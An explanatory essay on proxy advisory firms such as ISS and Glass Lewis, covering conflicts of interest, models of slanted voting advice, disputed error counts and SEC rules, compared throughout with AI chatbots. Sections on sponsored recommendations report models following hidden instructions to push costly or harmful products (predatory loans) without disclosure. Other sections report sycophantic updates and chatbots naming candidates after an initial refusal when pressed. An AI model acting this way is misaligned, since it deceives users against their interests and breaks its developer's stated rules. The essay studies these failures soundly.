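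ISS's main owner, Deutsche Börse, operates stock exchanges, so some of the companies ISS judges may also be its owner's customers. That is a possible conflict of interest, but not evidence of biased advice. Critics also accuse the firms of following the personal ideology of their managers or owners. *Shareholder Democracy and the Market for Voting Advice* (Câmara, Matsusaka and Shu, 2025) cites the House Judiciary Committee and the American Accountability Foundation, an activist group, as sources of this charge, and offers a different explanation based on what clients want to buy.

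### How an advisor gains from close votes

Even a proxy advisor with no consulting arm and no interest in the result has to persuade investors to buy its reports. If its public recommendation contained everything it knew, nobody would need to buy the report. Malenko and colleagues work out which combination of public recommendation and paid report earns the advisor the most money.

In their model, the advisor knows whether a proposal is good or bad. Shareholders who pay for the report learn this too and vote accordingly. The others see only the public recommendation. As in the model of shared errors, a shareholder's information matters only when the other votes are tied. Each shareholder's interest in the result, v, is the amount that approving a good proposal would gain them or approving a bad one would cost them. The report is then worth

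½ × v × the probability of a tie among the others

The ½ is there because a shareholder without the report would be right half the time in such a tie. The advisor can't change v, but its recommendation can make ties more likely.

Suppose 100 directors are up for election and shareholders know that 90% of such nominees are good. The advisor opposes all ten bad nominees and ten of the 90 good ones.

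| Recommendation | Good nominees | Bad nominees | Chance that the nominee is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 80 | 0 | 100% |
| Against | 10 | 10 | 50% |

Everyone votes for the 80 nominees the advisor supports. When it opposes a nominee, shareholders who haven't read the report can only guess, and the vote splits. If there are 25 shareholders and very few subscribe, the other 24 votes are tied in about 16% of the elections where the advisor opposes the nominee, or 3.2% of all 100 elections. For a shareholder with $1 million at stake in each election, the report is worth about $16,000 per election.

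Honest recommendations would earn the advisor nothing, because if it opposed only the ten bad nominees, everybody would vote correctly without paying for its report. If its recommendations contained no information, nearly everyone would vote for all 100 nominees, so again there would be almost no ties. The report itself should still be accurate, because subscribers would pay less for a misleading one. The advisor slants its recommendations against whichever result people expect, so if shareholders expected most proposals to fail, it would support too many of them.

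A 50% chance that an opposed nominee is good is ideal for the advisor only when very few shareholders subscribe. If each of the 25 shareholders has a 10% chance of subscribing, the paper's formula puts the ideal at 62%. The advisor then opposes about 26 of the 100 nominees, 16 of them good, so its opposition is more common and less convincing. The advisor has no incentive to slant its advice when shareholders are already unsure about a proposal, because the vote is likely to be close anyway, or when there is only one shareholder, because a tie is impossible. In both cases, its best policy is to give away no useful information.

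Simple rules allow an advisor to slant its recommendations without contradicting its reports. In 2017 Glass Lewis opposed two directors of the bank HSBC who each sat on six boards, but it acknowledged in its report that shareholders might still support them because of their experience and attendance. In 2024 ISS opposed Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, but it described in its report the "extraordinary growth" that Musk had to achieve to earn it. BlackRock and Vanguard voted for the package, and many small institutions voted against it. When large index funds depart from ISS's advice, critics often accuse them of being too friendly to management. Malenko and colleagues suggest that the funds may instead be correcting for the advice's slant.

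Other evidence fits the model but has simpler explanations. A study by Blonien and others, which the paper cites, found very few errors in ISS's recommendations to vote with management and more in those to vote against it. But an honest advisor could produce the same pattern. If 90 of 100 nominees were good and the advisor judged 90% of both good and bad nominees correctly, it would oppose nine good nominees and nine bad ones, so half of its "against" recommendations would be wrong. ISS has also opposed a steady share of pay plans and directors, although companies have adapted to its rules. A former employee of a proxy advisor told Hayne and Vance that new guidelines keep the firm "relevant", but ISS could also tighten its rules because investors' standards have risen.

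Câmara and colleagues question whether the chance of deciding a vote matters much to investors. Of 489,657 corporate elections between 2003 and 2018, only 2.7% had a margin below five percentage points, and the typical margin was 67 points. Malenko and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that close votes also attract more legal scrutiny, which makes a subscription more valuable as protection. They find that the advisor still slants its recommendations if investors want a moderate amount of protection. If investors want a great deal of it and reason carefully about when their votes matter, the recommendations become uninformative.

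### Whether to ban recommendations

Separating voting advice from consulting would not remove the incentive to create close votes. One possible remedy is to let proxy advisors sell reports but forbid them from making recommendations. Malenko and colleagues find that banning recommendations could make votes worse, because even a slanted recommendation gives small shareholders some information.

Suppose that three of the 25 shareholders read the reports. After an "against" recommendation, those three vote correctly and the other 22 in effect vote at random, so the majority is right about 74% of the time. About five of the 100 elections have the wrong result. If a ban left the 22 with no advice and they voted for every nominee, all ten bad directors would win, because three informed votes can decide a close election but can't outweigh 22 votes for the same nominee.

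According to the model, a ban would also lead more shareholders to read the reports, and the gain from this could outweigh the loss. In the example, though, at least 13 of the 25 shareholders would have to read them to defeat a bad nominee. A ban therefore looks most promising for companies with a few large shareholders who can afford the research, and least promising where most shareholders are small.

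### Advice for the average client

In Malenko and colleagues' main model all shareholders want the same thing. Câmara and colleagues assume instead that investors disagree about how much a proposal's social benefits should count against its financial return. If s is the social return and r the financial return, a fund that gives weight θ to social goals values the proposal at

θs + (1 − θ)r

Funds don't know s and r, so they buy a recommendation. The advisor chooses its own weight and recommends voting for any proposal that comes out positive under that weight. To maximise its profit, it uses an average of its clients' weights that gives the most influence to the clients who care most about their voting records. A fund that advertises its votes to attract socially minded savers may pay much more for suitable advice than an ordinary fund.

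For example, suppose an advisor has five clients. Four ordinary funds give social goals a weight of 0.1, and one socially responsible fund gives them 0.8 and cares four times as much about its voting record as each of the others. The average weight, counting the socially responsible fund four times, is 0.45. At that weight, a proposal with a social return of 2 and a financial return of −1 scores 0.35, so the advisor recommends voting for it. Four of the five clients would oppose it if they knew the facts, because by their own standards it scores −0.7. They still buy the advice and follow it, since over many proposals it serves them better than voting blindly.

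Nobody has bribed the advisor in this example, and its managers need not have political views. Competition between two firms may not solve the problem, because it can leave the investor in the middle with advice that suits it less well. If there were as many firms as types of investor, each investor would get advice that matched its goals, and the majority's informed preference would win. Custom policies could have a similar effect without new firms.

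The model could explain why ISS supported far more social and environmental proposals than funds did in 2017. But in 2025 and 2026, ISS backed almost no environmental proposals. Its clients' preferences may have changed, as the model would suggest, but political pressure could have had the same effect. Data on what individual clients pay would help distinguish these explanations.

### Sponsored recommendations by chatbots

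Advertising gives an AI developer much the same conflict of interest that its consulting arm gives ISS, because the developer earns money from companies whose products its chatbot may recommend. OpenAI had started putting advertisements in ChatGPT by April 2026. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 23 language models handle such conflicts. The models acted as booking assistants and had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Their instructions, which the customer could not see, encouraged them to favour the sponsors but did not require it.

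Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64.1% of customers who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. So a chatbot, unlike ISS's benchmark policy, can be more biased with some customers than with others.

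The models also often failed to disclose that a recommendation was sponsored. Claude 4.5 Opus, one of the models least likely to recommend the expensive flight, failed to disclose this 98% of the time. In a further test, GPT-5.1 recommended harmful services such as predatory loans in 71% of cases. Newer models may behave differently, and the experiment did not examine any company's actual advertising. Still, a mild hidden instruction was enough to make many models act against the customer's interest.

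Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured the effect on people by asking 2,012 regular readers to choose an e-book, which they could keep or exchange for a dollar. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored", so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. The last column shows how accurately participants could name the promoted books, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no promotion.

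| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

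Persuasion nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book, with no significant differences among the five models tested. Labels made the promotion easier to notice, but the share choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, which was not a statistically significant drop. Participants had little to lose from a poor choice of novel, and they might take more care over a loan or a medical treatment. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on disclosure alone, especially the kind ISS offers, which clients must request.

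Keeping advertising out of the chatbot's instructions seems more effective. Listing sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions, had only a small effect. This separation resembles ISS's firewall, except that an outsider can test it by running the same model with and without the sponsor's instructions, which is impossible with ISS's analysts. In a commercial product, however, only the developer and the company running the chatbot may know the instructions.

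Users can also protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four sponsorship experiments on 12 models and found that a user's request of about 30 tokens (roughly 20 words) removed the preference for sponsored products in every model. The request did not work for harmful sponsored services. An investor who reads ISS's report instead of relying on its recommendation gets similar protection. In both cases people have to know they need protection, and without labels, fewer than a quarter of the readers whom the chatbot tried to persuade noticed any bias.

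### Developers' own interests

A chatbot may have to answer questions about its developer's products, a rival's safety record or a law that would regulate the developer. This conflict is more direct than at ISS, which doesn't normally recommend how to vote on its own business. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) raises the possibility that a model could slant political answers towards a party that has paid the developer, or towards the views of its corporate owners. The experiments with flights and books can't confirm this suspicion, because they gave the models randomly chosen sponsors and did not involve the developers' own interests.

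Researchers could test for this kind of bias more easily than Li could at ISS, since they know who owns each model. They could ask every major chatbot to rate every developer's products and check whether each chatbot rates its own developer's products higher than the other chatbots do. The same comparison would work for proposed laws that affect one developer more than its rivals. A difference would not prove intent, because a model may have learned more about its own developer from its training data.

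The incentive to create close votes applies less to chatbot developers. Most people who ask a chatbot for advice are making their own decision, like the single shareholder in Malenko and colleagues' model, so the developer gains nothing from dividing them. It could still gain by reserving its best answers for paying customers. Advertising weakens that incentive, since a free answer that attracts more users can also bring in more money.

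AI developers may gain more than proxy advisers do from pleasing the user. In Câmara and colleagues' model, tailored advice benefits investors because they want to know which vote serves their goals. A chatbot's users may also want to hear that they are right. Câmara and colleagues cite a model by Ma and Xiong in which clients with mistaken beliefs receive advice that departs from their financial interest. A developer that depends on users coming back could similarly profit from confirming users' mistaken beliefs.

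The book experiment offers limited evidence that satisfaction is a poor measure of good advice. Participants who used a chatbot enjoyed the experience more than those who used the search engine, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it. This suggests that a developer that judges its chatbot by users' ratings could reward pleasant conversations without improving the advice. Salvi and colleagues did not test whether the chatbots flattered anyone, so the experiment does not show that developers profit from flattery.

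## Disputes over accuracy and the right to reply

When companies say a proxy advisor's report contains an "error", they can mean three different things. The report may contain a wrong fact, such as an incorrect figure for the chief executive's bonus, which the advisor should correct before the vote. The analyst may have the right facts but misapply the advisor's own published guidelines, in which case the advisor should review the analysis. Or the company may disagree with the guidelines themselves, and then it has to persuade the advisor to change them, which would affect every other company too.

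### Six disputes

In October 2019 the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large investors, wrote to the SEC about companies' complaints against ISS and Glass Lewis in public filings. Six of the cases in its letter show how much an error count depends on how "error" is defined.

| Company | The dispute | Kind of complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Kirby, 2016 | ISS treated a director as not independent because he had run a business that Kirby bought four years earlier. ISS's rule requires a five-year gap. | Disagreement with a guideline |
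| Thor Industries, 2016 | ISS opposed a share plan that allowed the transfer of stock options to a financial institution. Thor replied that nobody had ever made such a transfer. | Disagreement with a guideline |
| LCI Industries, 2017 | ISS relied on faulty information in LCI's own proxy statement about what executives would receive after a takeover. | Wrong fact |
| Meritage Homes, 2017 | ISS misread the bonus targets after Meritage changed the way it presented them. | Wrong fact |
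| Spok, 2017 | Spok disclosed that a director had missed two of five board meetings but didn't say which one. ISS guessed wrongly. | Wrong fact |
| Abbott Laboratories, 2018 | Abbott accused ISS of departing from its own criteria for choosing comparable companies. | Alleged misuse of a guideline |

There are six errors here if every contested recommendation counts as one, but three if only wrong facts in published reports count. A company's own faulty or confusing disclosure caused all three. Including drafts would add a fourth case, because ISS showed Abbott its report before publication and corrected two wrong facts.

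Kirby may have had a good argument that four years is long enough, but ISS applied its rule as written. The American Council for Capital Formation (ACCF), the business-backed critic of proxy advisors, still listed the case as an "analytical error". Thor deleted the clause that ISS disliked. ISS then supported the plan, which received 94% of the votes. Thor probably found it easier to give up a clause it had never used than to argue about it.

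A complaint that an advisor misapplied its own guidelines is the hardest kind for an outsider to check, because only subscribers receive the advisor's full report. The investors' council dismissed Abbott's accusation after reading a private rebuttal by ISS, which is not a neutral source. ACCF's review of most of the 2020 voting season found recommendations that appeared to contradict the advisors' stated policies, but it relied on the companies' accounts of those recommendations.

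Some disputes could be about either facts or method. In 2023 Schnitzer Steel complained that both advisors had wrongly included 1.4 million shares in their analysis of its share plan, inflating one of the scores by 50%. ISS refused to change its recommendation, and Schnitzer withdrew the plan, according to the Center On Executive Compensation, an employers' group. ISS made a factual error if the shares were not part of the plan, but the dispute was about method if ISS deliberately counts shares that Schnitzer would leave out.

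### Rival counts

A company can publicly contest a recommendation by sending its shareholders a supplemental proxy filing, which anyone can read on the SEC's website. Most counts of errors by proxy advisory firms start from these filings.

*Are Proxy Advisors Really a Problem?* (2018), written by the lawyer Placenti and commissioned by the American Council for Capital Formation, examined 107 cases from 2016, 2017 and most of 2018 in which companies disputed proxy advisors' reports. The Council of Institutional Investors reviewed the same cases and concluded that the advisors were responsible for factual errors in at most 18 reports, less than half the number of such errors Placenti had counted.

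The SEC (2019) made its own count when it proposed new rules for proxy advisors. Its staff classified filings by what the company alleged. A "factual error" meant data the company considered incorrect, and an "analytical error" meant a method it considered faulty. In a "policy dispute", the company accepted the facts and the method but thought the advisor's framework too simple or restrictive. The SEC had no category for misused guidelines. The Council of Institutional Investors reclassified the 2018 filings from the SEC's count in a second letter and again found fewer errors.

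| Count | Paid for by | Filings | Factual errors | Analytical errors | Policy disputes | All ISS and Glass Lewis reports in the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placenti, 2016–2018 | ACCF | 107 | 39 | 51 | 49 | 31,830 |
| Investors' council, same filings | The council | 107 | 18 at most | – | – | 31,830 |
| SEC, 2018 | US government | 84 | 17 | 28 | 58 | over 11,000 |
| Investors' council, same filings | The council | 84 | 7 | 13 | 50 | over 11,000 |

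(A filing can fall under several headings. The council thought that 13 of the SEC's 84 filings expressed no complaint at all.)

Both sides have a stake in the outcome. Businesses support ACCF, and their executives dislike negative recommendations on their pay. The investors' council received $37,000 from ISS and Glass Lewis in 2019, less than 1% of its revenue, and paid ISS about $19,600 a year for research. Its members are also the kind of investors who buy proxy advice, and they would probably bear some of the cost of regulation. The council disclosed these payments in its letter, which it had to correct a day later, partly because it had miscounted the errors.

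All of these counts are small relative to the number of reports. The 39 factual errors Placenti counted amount to 0.12% of reports, and the council's 18 amount to 0.06%. Including Placenti's analytical errors and disputes raises the rate to about 0.4%. For 2018, the council calculated that companies had alleged a factual or analytical error in 0.5% of reports using the SEC's classification, and in 0.3% using its own.

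These rates are weak evidence of how accurate the reports are, because a company has no reason to complain about a mistake in its favour. If an analyst overlooks a $5 million bonus and recommends approving the pay, nobody is likely to file a correction. The council found 67 filings from 2018 on questions in which the chief executive had a clear personal interest, and the company took the chief executive's side in every one.

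Disputes are better measured as a share of adverse recommendations than as a share of all reports. The university study *Firm Responses to Proxy Advisor Recommendations* (Ertimur, Kim and Pawliczek, 2025) examined 3,575 cases between 2011 and 2022 in which ISS or Glass Lewis opposed a company's pay proposal. The company replied in a public filing in 11.1% of them. That is far above the 0.4% rate for all reports, though many of the replies explained or defended the pay without alleging a mistake.

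Companies may also stay silent about real mistakes, because replying draws more investors' attention to the negative recommendation. Only 2.4% of companies replied when Glass Lewis alone had opposed their executive pay, compared with 18.8% when ISS alone had. Ertimur and colleagues suggest that publicising Glass Lewis's opposition usually hurts a company more than it helps, since Glass Lewis's advice changes fewer votes than ISS's. ACCF (2023) adds that companies that reply risk legal liability and worse relations with the advisors.

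Surveys of companies suggest a much higher error rate. In August 2018, 66% of respondents to a National Investor Relations Institute survey said they had noticed "factual errors or misunderstandings" in reports since June 2014. A typical company had four annual meetings in that period, so it received about eight reports from the two firms. If mistakes occurred at random, the 66% figure would imply that about one report in eight contained a mistake. But people with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey, and a "misunderstanding" could easily be a disagreement.

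ACCF counted at least 50 contested recommendations in 2021 and at least 64 in 2023. The advisors may have issued more negative recommendations, or companies may have become more willing to object, so the increase does not show that the advisors became less accurate. Estimating the error rate would require checking a random sample of reports, including favourable ones, against the companies' disclosures and the advisors' guidelines, which neither ACCF nor the investors' council did.

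### Checking advice against results

A proxy adviser's report can have every fact right, apply its guidelines correctly and still give bad advice. In Malenko and Malenko's model, a recommendation is right if it favours a proposal that makes the company more valuable. For most real votes, nobody can observe whether a proposal would make the company more valuable, because nobody can see what the company would have been worth had the vote gone the other way.

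Takeovers occasionally come close to testing whether proxy advisers were right. In 2016 ISS and Glass Lewis doubted that AMC's offer of $30 a share for Carmike, a rival cinema chain, was high enough, and Carmike disagreed. AMC later raised the offer to $33.06, and ISS recommended accepting it. The 10% increase suggests that the doubts were justified, yet Placenti counted the case as a factual error. The evidence is not conclusive, because AMC might have raised its offer for other reasons, or might have walked away.

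Votes on pay and directors usually have effects too small to see at one company. Suppose that following ISS's advice on pay adds 0.5% to a company's value, while companies' yearly returns vary by about 30 percentage points around the average for unrelated reasons. By the usual standard, the 0.5% stands out only if it is at least twice the random error in the average:

0.5 = 2 × 30 ÷ √n

This gives n = 14,400, or nearly five years of data on every company in the Russell 3000. The companies that followed the advice would also have to be similar to those that didn't.

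Researchers reduce the noise by looking at share prices over a few days and calculating the abnormal return, which is the part of a price change that the movement of the market doesn't explain. Ertimur, Ferri and Oesch found an average abnormal return of −0.52% in the three days around ISS's recommendations against pay in 2011 and 2012, according to a summary by Ertimur and colleagues. ISS may have alerted investors to badly designed pay, or investors may have feared that the company would adopt worse pay to satisfy ISS. More than half of the companies later reported changes to their pay, and share prices did not react to those changes.

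Larcker, McCall and Ormazabal found that share prices reacted negatively when companies changed pay to suit the advisors before the first say-on-pay votes. Their *Proxy Advisory Firms and Stock Option Repricing* (2013) looked at companies that replaced employees' stock options after a fall in the share price had made them worthless or nearly worthless. When companies followed the advisors' restrictions on such exchanges, the share price reacted less favourably, later operating performance was lower and more employees left.

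These findings are evidence against particular guidelines, though not against proxy advice as a whole. Companies chose whether to comply, and those that did may have already differed from those that didn't. For example, a company that needed its shareholders' approval for the exchange had more reason to satisfy ISS. Share price changes over a few days also reflect traders' expectations, which may be mistaken.

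For some votes, even perfect data on share prices would not show whether a recommendation was right, because investors with different aims can agree on a proposal's effects and still want different recommendations. ISS's Catholic policy, for example, can't be wrong in the way that its account of who missed Spok's board meetings can. So although a proxy advisor's precision is a clear concept, its actual level is largely unknown, and the argument about shared errors depends on it.

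### Consultation, review and reply

Each type of complaint has its own procedure and limits. Companies that object to a guideline can comment on the drafts that ISS publishes each autumn, before the guidelines take effect. But a company that discovers in April that a guideline doesn't fit its circumstances will have to wait until the following year for a new one.

Factual errors are easiest to correct before a proxy adviser publishes its report. ISS used to give S&P 500 companies a couple of days to review a draft, but it ended the practice in 2021. Since 2015, Glass Lewis has let US companies check the main data it uses. They see the data 48 hours before publication, without the analysis or the recommendation, so they can catch a wrong bonus figure but not a misapplied guideline.

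Showing companies the whole draft would catch more mistakes, but it would also let management lobby the analyst privately. This lobbying risk is greatest when shareholders and management are in conflict. In 2018 ISS corrected a report on Braemar Hotels and changed its recommendation after the company disclosed more about two directors' resignations. Braemar complained that it hadn't been able to review the report. The investors' council accepted that the complaint had merit, but warned that letting only one side of such a dispute see the draft would disadvantage the other.

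Companies have little time to reply once ISS publishes its report. ISS issues its reports 13 to 30 days before the shareholder meeting, and no more than 20 days before in the busy season. In a 2019 survey by Nasdaq and the US Chamber of Commerce, some companies said that up to 40% of their shares were voted in line with ISS within 48 hours of its recommendation. Company replies in the study by Ertimur and colleagues were typically about 2,400 words long, which is difficult for a small company to write in two days. A reply can affect a vote already cast only if the investor reads it and changes the ballot.

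Replies rarely change the outcome. Ertimur and colleagues found 32 cases, 8% of those with a reply, in which the advisor switched from "against" to "for". In those cases, support for the pay was about 25 percentage points higher, close to the drop that Malenko and Shen estimate a negative ISS recommendation causes. Where the advisor didn't switch, companies that replied received no more support than those that didn't reply, and about 5 points less if both advisors had opposed the pay.

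The replies may not have caused that 5-point shortfall. Companies can see early voting figures and may reply because they are losing, and a filing may arrive too late for many investors to read. Share prices rose an average of 0.61% around replies to opposition from both advisors, which suggests that some investors learned something useful from the replies. Still, a reply seems to help with the vote mainly by persuading the advisor, so the firm that made the recommendation in effect also judges the appeal.

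The advisors changed their minds more often when companies wrote about disclosure or employment agreements, and less often when they objected to the choice of comparable companies or the assessment of performance. This roughly fits the idea that the firms correct factual errors but defend their methods. In 2023, for example, Monolithic Power Systems objected to how Glass Lewis had valued replacement share awards. Glass Lewis kept its negative recommendation, and shareholders approved the pay with 56.9% of the vote. The 32 cases leave out any reversals that companies won in private.

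Companies wanted a guaranteed opportunity to respond. The SEC said in *Exemptions From the Proxy Rules for Proxy Voting Advice* (2020) that it wanted investors to have "more transparent, accurate, and complete information", but it repealed the rule's notice requirement in 2022 before enforcing it. Companies' ability to reply to ISS therefore still depends largely on the procedures ISS chooses to offer.

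### Seven chatbots and the voting rules

Researchers can check some chatbot answers, such as when voter registration closes, against official documents without waiting for a complaint.

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the consultancy Dewey Square Group to test seven AI services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features. The questions came from Google's autocomplete suggestions and concerned 63 close races. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) gives the results. McQue (2026) reported on them for the broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

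In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained an outdated or inaccurate fact. The researchers judged that 5.9% could cause real trouble, such as making someone miss a deadline or go to vote on the wrong day. Claude gave wrong or outdated information in about one in three answers on voting, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. When the researchers asked voting questions in Spanish, 32% of the responses were refusals, malfunctions or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

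Other tests produced very different figures.

| Test in 2026 | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gardner, voting questions | Answers that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| Gardner, voting questions | Answers with an outdated or inaccurate fact | 13.9% |
| Gardner, all questions | Answers with a clear factual error | 5.1% |
| Gardner, all questions | Answers with a clear error or misleading claim | 10.9% |
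| Forum AI, election questions | Answers with at least one factual error | nearly 36% |
| Forum AI, election questions | Answers that failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |
| Washington Post, voter guides | Failures to state the congressional district | 48% |

Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on the Forum AI study, which tested four chatbots. The study's 90% figure includes answers with accurate facts but poorly chosen sources, so it is closer to a count of every dispute with ISS than to a count of factual errors. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots write more than 3,000 guides for addresses across the United States. The 48% figure partly measures omissions, but the guides also contained plainly false statements, such as ChatGPT's listing of a Missouri Senate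 race that did not exist.

The rates for proxy advisors count public complaints, while the chatbot researchers looked for errors themselves, so these figures don't show that ISS is far more accurate than a chatbot. The same kind of audit might find many more mistakes in ISS's reports, including ones nobody complained about.

The developers' replies resembled those of proxy advisors. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises what they told NPR. Anthropic objected that the researchers ran part of the test through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit answered that it had compared the interface with the website and found similar results. Publishing both sets of answers could settle this dispute. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's responses to election questions. Meta,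 whose chatbot was only in NPR's own test, pointed to its spending on safety.

In that test, reporters posed as three New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five refused at first, and Grok said it couldn't and wouldn't tell the user whom to vote for. But when the reporters said they were in a hurry and asked again, every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and conservative voters. None gave a list to the independent.

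The complaint here is about broken rules, not factual errors in the lists. If a developer has a rule against recommending candidates, its chatbot broke that rule, much as Abbott said ISS had ignored its own criteria. OpenAI replied that the experiment was designed to elicit a particular response and did not represent ordinary use. Anthropic said that Claude's lists only applied the criteria in the prompts, and that requests for voting advice made up about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September. That figure is useful, but with many millions of conversations it could still represent a large number of people.

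### Testing models against their published rules

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how the companies' models should behave. They are the nearest equivalent of ISS's voting guidelines, because outsiders can read them and compare them with what the models do. But they cover far more situations and leave more to judgement. A rule against flattering users, for example, is much harder to check than a rule to oppose any director who sits on more than five boards.

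*SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers with 2,360 prompts, using other language models to judge the answers against the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's models followed the rules most closely, and the best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 84% on Anthropic's constitution. The researchers designed the prompts to test specific rules, so the score doesn't mean that Claude misbehaved in 16% of ordinary conversations. The models are more than a year old. As an example from real use, the study cites an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model more sycophantic, contrary to OpenAI's rules.

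A language model acting as judge can check thousands of answers, but it may misread a rule in the same way as the model it is judging. Kohli's panel of nine models is a reason for caution, because it amounted to about two independent opinions. Having people check a sample would show how serious the problem is.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), the judge received the whole Model Spec and had to label each answer as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. The "ambiguous" label is useful because it separates cases where a model breaks a clear rule from cases where the rule doesn't settle the question. Counts of proxy advisors' errors have no such label.

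*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Model Spec in which no answer can comply with every rule. A user asks the model to add comments to some code and return only the code, but the code contains a mistake that stops it from running. The model has to break either the rule against changing anything the user didn't ask it to change or the rule that code should normally run.

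Xie and colleagues divided OpenAI's Model Spec into 405 rules, grouped the related ones and had a language model look for conflicts. The spec ranks its rules by authority, which settles conflicts between ranks, so the search covered only pairs of equal rank. For each conflict, the model had to describe a situation in which both rules applied and explain why no answer could satisfy both. It reported 13 conflicts, and the researchers confirmed five by hand. OpenAI responded positively and began internal discussions. The same method could be applied to ISS's guidelines, although these are mostly narrower rules that each lead to a single vote.

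ISS's guidelines take effect on a stated date, so a company knows which version to hold ISS to. OpenAI, by contrast, updates its Model Spec and its models on separate schedules, and according to Xie and colleagues, outsiders don't know which version a model was trained on. A model that seems to break a rule may have been trained on an older version. Developers could remove this doubt by stating which version they used when they release a model.

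### Correcting an AI verdict

When ISS misjudges a company, the company knows, and ISS can send a corrected report to the same clients before they vote. A candidate whom a chatbot leaves out of a voter guide isn't notified, and the guide's readers aren't sent a correction. In the Washington Post's test, Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. Even if those politicians find out and the developer fixes the mistake, people who read the earlier guide will still have the wrong information.

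Because the developer usually stores users' conversations, it could in principle find everyone to whom its chatbot had given a false registration deadline and send them the right one. This would mean reading people's political questions, which many users would dislike. A notice that appears only when the user next opens the conversation would be less intrusive. Any correction would have to reach users before the deadline to be useful.

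Public verdicts are easier to answer. A platform that shows an AI fact-check beneath a post can display the writer's reply alongside it, which would be better than what most companies get from ISS. As with ISS, somebody would have to decide whether to withdraw a mistaken verdict, and a second AI model might repeat the first one's mistake.

So far, corrections have come mainly through researchers and journalists. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* describes how the group's tests led to better safeguards in the German version of Copilot in 2024. Anthropic said in 2026 that it had recently updated Claude's instructions for requests for voting advice. These changes improve a chatbot's general behaviour but offer little to a person with a complaint about a single answer, who lacks the publicity of a large study.

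People can also try to change the sources a chatbot uses. Schaul and Duncan traced many errors to websites with false information, some of it apparently written with AI, and getting such a page corrected may improve later answers. But political campaigns already write material for chatbots to repeat, so a candidate with money can just as easily use this method to distort an accurate answer.

For voting dates, a data check like Glass Lewis's would suit both sides. Election officials could confirm the deadlines in a developer's database before the chatbot used them, but would have no say over how it described the candidates. OpenAI and Anthropic had already arranged for partners to supply trusted election information in 2026, and their chatbots still made significant errors. The developer would therefore also have to make sure the chatbot used the checked dates instead of whatever it found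 on the web.

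## The legal status of a recommendation

Companies depend on ISS's own procedures for a chance to reply because the SEC's attempt to guarantee one did not last. The dispute over that attempt was mainly about whether the law should treat a recommendation as a request for votes, professional advice, an opinion protected by free-speech law, or in effect a decision. The adviser has different duties in each case, and owes them to different people.

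| What the recommendation is | What the adviser must do | Whom the duty protects |
|---|---|---|
| A request for votes | File the advice with the regulator or meet the conditions for an exemption | Shareholders, and indirectly the company |
| Professional advice | Act with care and loyalty, and disclose conflicts of interest | The client |
| An opinion | Avoid fraud and defamatory falsehoods | Anyone deceived or defamed |
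| In effect, a decision | Explain it, and allow human review and a challenge | The person judged |

These categories can overlap. ISS, for example, has registered with the SEC as an investment adviser and still claims free-speech protection for its recommendations.

### The SEC's 2020 rule

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 forbids anyone to solicit a shareholder's proxy in breach of the SEC's rules, but Congress did not define "solicit". Judge Henderson (2025), in *Institutional Shareholder Services, Inc. v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, recounts how the SEC defined it. Since 1956 the SEC has generally counted any communication "reasonably calculated" to make shareholders give, withhold or revoke a proxy. In 2019 it issued guidance suggesting that proxy advice met this test, and in 2020 it added such advice to its definition. The new wording covered firms that sell voting recommendations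 and market this expertise separately from other investment advice, but it excluded answers to unprompted requests.

A proxy advisor now had to file its recommendations with the SEC unless it qualified for an exemption. ISS accepted in court that it would have to seek the exemption to stay in business, so the rule's main effect was to impose the exemption's three conditions. The firm had to disclose its conflicts of interest, make its advice available to the company concerned no later than to its clients, and have a way of telling clients about the company's response before the meeting. In the Warner Bros. case, ISS would have had to let the company see its advice by 8 April and be ready to alert clients to any reply before the vote on 23 April.

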